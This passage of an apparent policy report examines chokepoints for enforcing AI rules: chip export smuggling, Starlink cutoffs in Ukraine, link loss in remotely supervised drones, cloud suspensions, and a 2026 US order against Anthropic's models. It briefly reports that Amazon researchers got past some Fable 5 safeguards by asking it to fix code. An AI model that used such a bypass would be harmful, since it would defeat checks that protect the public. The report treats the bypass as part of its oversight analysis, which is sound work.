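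The alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion, which would buy about 67,000 chips at an illustrative $300,000 per eight-chip server. If each chip could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days, together they could carry out about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice California's threshold. In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Location checks after the sale might have revealed that some of these servers had moved, but factory records alone could not.

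### Whether to keep production concentrated

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group that is deeply worried about advanced AI. He wants governments to keep the ability to stop AI development, which he thinks they could lose without noticing, but he does not assume they should stop it now.

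Barnett's plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. For this to work, governments must know where new chips go. Because few factories make these chips, inspectors have few places to watch, and a country that wants to cheat has nowhere else to buy. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. He also thinks that if many countries learned to make AI chips, this would be difficult to reverse. He would therefore use export controls on chip-making machines to stop the skills and equipment from spreading, or at least to keep the machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.

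Concentration also means that one disaster can stop most of the supply. Factories in Taiwan make around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to a 2024 figure from the Bangkok Post. An earthquake is probably less dangerous than a blockade. TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours of the strong earthquake in April 2024. A blockade could be much worse because Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so China could threaten to stop chip production without damaging any factories.

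A war over Taiwan would slow the growth of AI computing everywhere, but Barnett gives reasons to doubt that this would help those who want AI development to slow down. He expects a conflict to increase the pressure for more advanced AI and to make an agreement between the United States and China nearly impossible. The damage also would not affect chips already in use.

Monitoring does not require all the factories to be on one island, though. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and it keeps the records for its new sites too. Inspectors who can watch five factories can probably watch fifteen, which is still far fewer than the number of data centres. Whether the host country will let inspectors in matters more. Spreading production among countries that allow inspections is consistent with Barnett's minimum demand and would make the supply less vulnerable to a war or blockade, but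 everyone would remain just as dependent on ASML.

The harder objection is that restrictions encourage the competitors they are meant to prevent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before the main American controls of 2022, so it would keep pursuing that goal if they were lifted. But a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse Chinese machine. Once the factory can't buy from ASML, the Chinese toolmaker gains a customer and the practice it needs to improve.

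### How long China will depend on foreign suppliers

China is catching up faster in some technologies than in others. According to ChinaTalk, its machines for etching and for depositing thin layers of material are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although its companies would struggle to make enough of them. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Export controls on these tools have probably already lost much of their effect. Controls on memory may weaken too, since Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design.

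Lithography is the exception. According to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could halt advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Chinese companies have prepared by buying early, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on new sales would therefore not affect them until towards the end of the decade, unless their existing machines began to fail without servicing.

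In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to get from its first prototypes to machines that factories could run around the clock, so large-scale production in China before the early 2030s would be fast, though it might happen, especially if AI speeds up the engineering.

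American officials have worried that China might obtain an EUV machine sooner by getting one illegally. In June 2026 Lutnick raised the possibility that one had already arrived, and ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). A single smuggled machine would be valuable to study but hard to keep running without ASML's parts.

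The EUV chokepoint will therefore probably last several more years, but it only limits how many chips China can make. SMIC and Huawei already produce AI processors with DUV machines, and a safety agreement that counted only TSMC's output would miss them. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, and China has less reason to allow this as it becomes able to replace more of its foreign suppliers.

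## Satellite links under one company's control: Starlink in Ukraine

A satellite operator can cut off a customer almost at once, while a chip supplier may need months or years to affect one. SpaceX has had this power in Ukraine since 2022, when the country's army began to rely on its Starlink service. Ukrainian soldiers use Starlink to communicate, watch the front and steer drones, so its record there is also evidence of how far people can rely on a satellite link to supervise machines remotely.

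### How SpaceX switches service on and off

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box that exchanges signals with satellites a few hundred kilometres up. Because the satellites are so low, a message and its reply usually take less than a tenth of a second, which lets a pilot steer a drone by live video. A drone flying at 160 km/h covers less than 5 metres in that time. Through older communications satellites, which are about 36,000 km up, the same exchange takes nearly half a second, and the drone covers about 20 metres.

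Each terminal has its own identity, belongs to a customer's account, and uses GPS to determine its location. SpaceX's network divides the ground into hexagonal cells and controls which cells, and which terminals in them, get a signal. The company can therefore refuse service remotely in several ways, each of which requires different information.

| What SpaceX blocks | Who loses the link | What SpaceX has to know |
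|---|---|---|
| An area | Everyone in those cells, on either side of a war | Where the boundary should run |
| A terminal | The users of that device | Who is using it |
| An account | Every terminal on the account | Who the customer really is |
| Fast movement | Anyone whose terminal exceeds a set speed | Nothing about the user |

The speed limit applies to how fast the terminal moves, not how fast it sends data. A drone can still fly faster than the limit, but its pilot loses the connection.

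### Crimea, September 2022

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals from SpaceX and foreign donors, according to a Reuters investigation published that July.

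Starlink did not cover Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine was planning an attack on Russian warships at the Crimean port of Sevastopol and asked SpaceX to extend coverage there. Musk refused because he feared that the attack could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. He later said that American sanctions also prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without the US government's permission.

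Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk gave a widely known but flawed account of this episode, in which Musk ordered existing coverage disabled. Musk denied this after the book came out, and Isaacson conceded the flaw. In the corrected account, Musk declined to extend coverage to another area and did not cut off anyone's existing service. The attackers had no link in either version.

The refusal still alarmed senators. Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that no private citizen could "have the last word" on American national security (Dennis and Tiron, 2023, *Elon Musk's Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*). Other senators asked the Pentagon why Musk, rather than an American official, was deciding when Ukraine could use the network.

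### Kherson, late September 2022

The Reuters investigation described a separate and more serious episode. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, in southern Ukraine, and part of Donetsk province. Ukrainian forces were trying to retake Kherson at the time. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the coverage cells went dark on an internal map. One of the three dated this to 30 September, and the other two remembered only that it was around then.

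Soldiers near the front lost contact with each other. Drones stopped sending pictures of Russian positions, and artillery units that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the cut for the failure to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson. Accounts of the outage's length range from several hours to several days.

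A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not specify any error, and Musk and Nicolls did not respond. In *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, Zadorozhnyy also cites Musk's March 2025 promise that, however much Musk disagreed with policy on Ukraine, Starlink would "never turn off its terminals".

SpaceX probably cut the service deliberately. The three people told Reuters that coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia. That makes it unlikely that SpaceX had merely kept service off over Russian-held land to deny it to Russian troops, and then been slow to switch it on as the Ukrainians advanced. The three sources are anonymous, but several Ukrainians who were in the area or in touch with the troops separately described the loss of signal. Musk's reason is less certain, although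 all three sources thought it was again the fear of nuclear retaliation.

The troops could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX in California. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon for an explanation but learned little.

### Who paid, and what SpaceX owed Ukraine

A dispute over money followed within weeks. In October 2022 Musk wrote that SpaceX would have spent $100 million on Ukraine by the end of the year and "cannot fund the existing system indefinitely". The next day he announced that the company would keep paying. Governments were already sharing the cost. Poland, for example, has bought about 25,000 terminals and pays for their subscriptions. It had spent about $89 million by July 2025.

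In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for attacks and had taken steps to prevent it. A few months later the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for the service in Ukraine. It did not publish the terms, but the research firm Quilty Space puts the value at $537 million.

SpaceX has a reasonable defence of its conduct in 2022. It supplied a service that no state could have provided at that speed and scale, and Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, credits Starlink with preserving "the whole state". According to Dennis and Tiron, SpaceX was receiving no American money for the service when it refused the Crimea request, and no known contract obliged it to support attacks. Helping with one could also have endangered its satellites, because Russia had warned the United Nations that it might treat commercial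 satellites used in the war as targets. Some senior American officials shared Musk's concern about nuclear escalation.

That defence works well for Crimea, since a company that donates a service can reasonably decline to extend it to a naval attack. It works less well for Kherson, where soldiers had already advanced expecting their links to work. SpaceX could have warned them before withdrawing the service, but nothing in Reuters' account suggests that it did. The lack of a contract also does not explain why Musk should be the one to weigh the risk of nuclear war. He had discussed that risk with Biden administration officials for weeks, but Reuters does not report that any of them approved the order.

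The Pentagon's funding gave Washington more say over where Ukraine could use Starlink. When Ukraine wanted to use it over Russian territory, its defence ministry asked the US government for approval and more than $1 billion in funding, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. In 2022, Ukraine had asked SpaceX about using Starlink in Crimea.

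### Shutting out Russian users in February 2026

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries and registered them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the end of 2025 they had mounted some on drones that could hit targets up to 80 km behind the front line. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how one Russian unit used drones guided by live video against vehicles on the road from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas.

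SpaceX could not easily identify the Russian accounts because they were in other people's names, and it could not switch off the front-line cells without also cutting off the Ukrainians. The news report *Russian drones use Starlink* says that Fedorov, who had become defence minister, contacted the company and said it started work immediately.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, which it could apply without identifying users. The Insider reports that by 31 January 2026, terminals in Ukraine lost their signal above 90 km/h. Attack drones often fly faster than that, so the limit could disconnect them without affecting stationary terminals in trenches or hospitals. It would also have disconnected lawful users in fast cars or trains.

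Slower Russian users, such as troops with a terminal in a dugout, could still connect. On 2 February Ukraine's government therefore announced a "whitelist", a register of approved terminals. Terminals not on it would stop working. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) attributes this to Russia's use of Starlink on drones. Soldiers registered through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, while civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. Many soldiers had bought their own terminals, and Fedorov assured them they could register these without handing them over to their units, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

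The nationwide block took effect on 5 February, about a week after SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a speed limit. Shortly before 3 a.m. in Kyiv, Musk shared the Ukrainian government's guide to registration, and Russian users then began to report that terminals were disconnecting all along the front, according to *'Catastrophe' for Russia as forces lose Starlink access across front line* (Post, 2026).

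Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many places, but he had an interest in saying so. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, listed the block as one cause of worse Russian communications, but also recorded Russian gains in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk. The effect on drones is clearer. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington judged that the block was already weakening Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply routes. Two weeks later, a Ukrainian officer said in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026) that Russian drone pilots had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. He also said that they had alternatives to Starlink and only needed time to expand them.

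The block also disconnected some Ukrainians. Officials updated the register once a day, so anyone who applied just after an update had to wait for the next one. Beskrestnov acknowledged problems for people who had not promptly submitted their private terminals, and bne IntelliNews reports that he said Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered in time. Nobody seems to have published a count of the terminals affected. If the owners of 2% of 50,000 lawful terminals missed the deadline, 1,000 terminals would have lost service.

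A register of AI chips or cloud customers would involve the same choice. An operator that blocks everything not on the list cuts off honest people who registered late, but one that blocks only known offenders lets through those who use front men. Ukraine's government could accept cutting off late registrants because stopping the drones was urgent and a soldier could register quickly, but a wrongly blocked hospital or power station might not be able to wait a day.

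### Starshield and the speed limits of late 2026

The speed limit stayed in force after February, so Ukraine's own fast drones needed an exemption. They got it through Starshield, the military version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for the US government. The government has bought some dedicated Starshield satellites, but the service mainly uses the ordinary Starlink network, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Ukrainian units used Starlink terminals with special accounts that lifted the limit, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Germany reportedly pays for the current contract, which runs until April 2027. Ukraine thus depended on German funding as well as on the US government, which controlled the exemption, and SpaceX, which applied it through its network.

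In mid-October 2026 the exemption stopped working without warning. Drones lost their connections at speeds that different units reported as anywhere from 72 to 161 km/h. NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that troops near Huliaipole cancelled some missions. The limit also hampered the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against jet-powered Shaheds, the attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. An interceptor held to 160 km/h has almost no chance of stopping a Shahed flying at 400 km/h unless it is already in the Shahed's path.

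Full service returned on 24 October, when Ukraine's defence ministry recorded stable links at more than 400 km/h, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026). Reuters reported in *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) that the limit was back at 161 km/h (100 mph) by 12 November. Military sources later said that it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026). The limit was still in place at the beginning of December.

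The people who could have given the October order all deny it or blame someone else. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters, in the story that The Straits Times carried, that it came from inside the White House. The United States was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer whether anyone else there had. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it a matter for SpaceX and Musk, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

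Musk did admit to restricting ordinary Starlink. He accused Ukraine's military of using the civilian service for offensive drone strikes and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that the army could not have used civilian terminals for long-range strikes because they already stopped working above 70–90 km/h in Ukraine and did not work in Russia at all, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). Another Ukrainian military source had put the limit for ordinary terminals on drones at 160 km/h, which would make Musk's accusation more plausible.

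Musk said that Starlink's published terms allow "civilian or defensive use", but the passage quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) describes the service as not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Read strictly, this wording would exclude the interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities as well as the drones that attack Russian troops.

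An order from the White House is the best-supported explanation for October, although nobody has published a document that proves it. The evidence about November is thinner. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Kyiv there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue. SpaceX's account is hard to believe if the military sources are right, because a fault is unlikely to begin at exactly 100 mph and stop at the edge of occupied territory. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that NATO could not tell who was responsible either.

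Official inquiries have made little progress. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether American officials had approved the October limits. In their letter, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), they noted that the US Space Force administers at least some of the contracts. The inspector general declined and said the matter was for the Pentagon itself to handle. In November two Democratic senators told Musk to preserve all of SpaceX's records on the subject since 1 September. They cannot yet compel the company to hand anything over, but their party takes control of the Senate in January 2027.

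*Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an aide who said that Starshield was created partly because of congressional concern about Musk's control of Starlink. Government control may reassure Washington that no businessman can overrule it, but it did little for Ukraine, which lost service just as suddenly as in 2022 and had even more trouble finding out who had made the decision. A country that relied on an American chip licence or an American cloud company to stop a dangerous AI system would be in a similar position.

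### When a weapon loses its link

Ukraine now uses satellite links for many kinds of uncrewed weapon. Reuters found that by 2025 it had fitted Starlink antennas to some bomber drones and to naval drones, whose operators steer and identify targets by video. According to Cook, Ukrainian pilots were using Starshield in 2026 to guide interceptors and to attack depots and command posts up to 125 miles (200 km) behind the front. Other drones carry supplies to soldiers.

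Many people want a human to approve or stop an AI-controlled weapon's attacks. Either arrangement could accurately be described as having a human in control, but they work differently when the link fails. A lost link prevents the attack if the weapon must wait for a person's approval, but lets it go ahead if the weapon attacks unless a person sends a stop command.

Losing a satellite link can be a common-cause failure. If someone switches off service in an area or changes the rules for an account, operators simultaneously lose contact with every drone that depends on that service, and a backup terminal on the same network will not help.

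Designers can limit the danger by making a drone break off its attack unless it keeps receiving a permission signal. With a 30-second timeout, it would fly another 1.3 km at 160 km/h, or 3.3 km at 400 km/h, after the last signal before breaking off. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle, but stopping a drone can do more harm than stopping a research job. An interceptor that turns back may let a Shahed reach an apartment block, and a bomber drone that loses its link over a town could crash there.

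Armies therefore have a strong reason to want weapons that work without a link, and an unreliable supplier adds to that reason. After the October cut, a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi, "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come." Ukraine can look for other satellite operators, and it can also give its drones more autonomy. Both sides already use drones with software that keeps following a target in the last part of an attack after jamming has cut off the pilot.

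A person has usually chosen the target for those drones before the link fails. A 2012 Pentagon directive barred some American weapons from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. An army that follows such a rule gives up some attacks whenever the link is down, so frequent cuts make the rule harder to follow. Drones allowed to select targets by themselves could keep fighting during a cut-off, but their operators could not call them back.

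## Cloud companies that cut off customers, and those that decline to

Cloud companies can cut off a customer as easily as SpaceX can, and several have done so publicly. Their record is the best evidence of how they might behave as enforcers, one of the four roles Heim and colleagues propose for them in AI regulation. Each case below raises five questions: who made the decision, what rule they applied, what evidence they had, how quickly the service stopped, and whether the customer could appeal.

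### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon's cloud. On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. In the previous weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Amazon said it could not serve a customer that was unable to find and remove such posts. Parler had no other host ready and was offline for about five weeks.

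Amazon suspended Parler under its own terms of service, without a government order. Because the posts were public, Amazon could collect evidence without looking at anything private. Parler sued on 11 January, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. Ten days later a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to make Amazon restore the service, because Parler had not shown that it was likely to win and the contract let Amazon suspend a customer that broke the rules. A customer that sues its host over a suspension will usually be offline while it waits for a ruling.

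### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a few months earlier. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. Companies that break such sanctions risk heavy fines, and people who do so deliberately can go to prison.

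Microsoft supplied the court's email. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft disputes this, but its own version has varied. In June its president, Brad Smith, said it had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, but that does not rule out the loss of one person's account. Later that month, Satariano and Smialek (2025) wrote in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended Khan's account, and that the company said it had consulted the court about the decision.

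In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the International Criminal Court (ICC) to Parliament, whose own technical staff can switch any member's email on or off.

All these statements would be true if Microsoft had told the court that it could no longer serve Khan, and the court had then given up his account to protect everyone else's. Nobody has published the messages that would show whether this happened. Either way, Khan lost the account because of an American order, and a cloud company may not have to cut off a user itself if it can get the customer to do it.

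Microsoft also seems to have had some choice. The United States later sanctioned eight of the court's judges and both deputy prosecutors during 2025, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft said in June that it had changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of the first four judges sanctioned. Those sanctions closely resembled the ones on Khan, so the law probably gave Microsoft more discretion in his case than it had first assumed, perhaps because serving a court is different from serving one of its officials.

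### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Two months later Microsoft cut off a whole company, the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (WorldECR, 2025). On 28 July Microsoft abruptly ended Nayara's access to email, Teams and other products, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, and blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

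Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court temporarily protect one side while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. The court issued notice to Microsoft that Monday. Microsoft restored full service at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The company said it was committed to all its customers "in India and worldwide" and was in talks with the European Union, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

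Nayara withdrew its petition once the service was back, according to Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. No judge therefore ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut it off, although Nayara announced that the court had decided in its favour. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

The EU did not lift its sanctions during those two days, so Microsoft must have changed its reading of them or its view of the risks. EU sanctions bind European companies and business done in the EU, but it is less clear how far they bind an American company's Indian subsidiary. A company in that position has a reason to cut service first and take legal advice afterwards, because a breach could bring a fine, while an unnecessary suspension usually only angers a customer. Nayara could resist because it was large and could turn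 to an Indian court with power over Microsoft's local subsidiary, whereas a small firm might simply have lost its email.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft enforced its terms against a government. Those terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In early 2025, employees and news reports raised concerns about how Israel's military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in the war in Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms.

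On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

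In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content at any point and had instead checked its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Smith thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

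Microsoft made its decision 50 days after the first article, by which time the recordings had probably been moved. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes The Guardian's finding that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can move 1,000 terabytes in about 22 hours, so a customer that learns of an investigation can leave long before the host reaches a decision. Microsoft could have frozen the storage in August, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report against a government it had cleared three months earlier.

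### What a host cannot see in a government account

Both reviews probably drew on the same kind of records, but only the second found a problem, because by then The Guardian had described what to look for. A storage bill does not show what a customer has stored. At the standard rate for digital telephone calls, 8,000 bytes a second, 1,000 terabytes could hold about 35 million hours of calls, but the same amount of data could also be drone video or backups of ordinary office files.

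Microsoft also said it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or see into the Israeli ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. When a ministry spreads its work this way, each supplier sees only part of it. One company may store the recordings while another's AI model transcribes them, and the ministry's own software may then combine the transcripts with other intelligence.

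Some governments also use classified data centres that cloud companies have separated from the public network. Employees with security clearance may know more about what happens there, but secrecy laws restrict whom they can tell.

When a cloud company hosts military AI, the most important facts are often the hardest for it to observe. Microsoft's terms, for example, require customers to keep human oversight of AI. Its records might show that a unit used a translation service for 10,000 hours in a month, but not whether an officer checked a translation before someone ordered an air strike. An investigator would need the unit's own logs and the chance to question its staff to find that out. A parliament, a court or a military inspector might get that access, but a supplier almost certainly would not. A cloud company can still withdraw its service after someone else establishes the facts, but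 that depends on leaks or on a government willing to investigate itself.

### The order against two AI models in June 2026

In 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from AI services for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 11 June Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning.

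Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic says it received a letter at 5:21 p.m. that barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

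It did so because it could not check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. An email address and an American payment card do not prove the user is an American citizen. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, as worded, British staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

The evidence was disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same minor weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had brought the order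 on itself by dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. The report later led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

Amazon had several interests in the matter as Anthropic's investor, host, reseller and competitor. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not disclose those conversations. The researchers found the problem by typing requests to the model, as any customer could have, so the case provides little evidence of how well a host can monitor a developer through its data centres.

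Anthropic complied while objecting that the order did not follow "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". US export law exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so Anthropic had little chance of a quick appeal and negotiated instead. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos when the order was lifted.

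Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, among other conditions, and kept the power to reimpose the ban. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic.

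### How the five cases compare

| Case | Who decided | Rule | Evidence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | Amazon | Amazon's terms | Public posts | About a day after notice | A judge refused to restore service |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed: Microsoft or the court | US sanctions | A name on a list | Within about three months | None known |
| Nayara, July 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | A name on a list | Ten days after the sanctions | Court petition; service back in two days without a ruling |
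| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft's terms | Press reports, then business records | 50 days after the first report | None known |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export controls | Amazon's report | Under five hours after the letter | Negotiation; Fable back in under three weeks |

Most of the delay in these cases came before companies began cutting off service. They moved fastest when they could see the evidence without opening a customer's files or when a government had already made the decision, and slowest when they had to work out what a customer was doing. Cloud companies would therefore find it much easier to follow a law requiring them to carry out an official order against a named account than one requiring them to recognise a dangerous training run and stop it.

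None of the four cloud cases involved enforcing a public safety law. Amazon acted against incitement to violence, but it did so under a private contract and amid intense publicity. The June order was about security and came closest to the kind of intervention that AI safety proposals describe, but the government used export law, which is designed to keep technology from foreigners. The order did not bar Americans from using Fable, which would have made it a poor remedy if Fable really had been dangerous. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

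These cases are unrepresentative because hosts routinely suspend accounts that send spam, spread malware or fail to pay, and hardly anyone reports it. Those routine suspensions are evidence that a host can enforce a clear rule against a small customer, but weaker evidence about whether it would act against a government or an AI developer that pays it billions of dollars a year.

### Governments that rent from American companies

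A country that relies on American cloud companies is exposed to at least three kinds of US law. Sanctions can bar a company from serving a named person or organisation. Export controls can keep a technology from whole nationalities, as they did in June. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities obtain data.

Under the CLOUD Act, a company within US jurisdiction that receives a warrant or similar legal order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Congress passed the Act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, which made the case moot. A company can ask a court to cancel an order in some circumstances, for instance if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would break the law of a country, such as Britain, that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive,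 Anton Carniaux, told French senators that the company could not guarantee that it would never pass French public data to American authorities without France's consent, though this had never happened.

A ministry can protect its data from such US orders by encrypting it and keeping the keys, because the Act does not require companies to decrypt data they cannot read. But encryption does not keep a service running, and it makes it harder for the cloud company's safety checks to detect misuse.

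In Britain, for example, 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud platforms, all of them American, in the 2023/24 financial year, according to *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026). The figure rises to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations if software that runs on those platforms is included. Of the £17.7 billion they spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to the cloud companies or their resellers. Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched market power, but accepted voluntary commitments from them.

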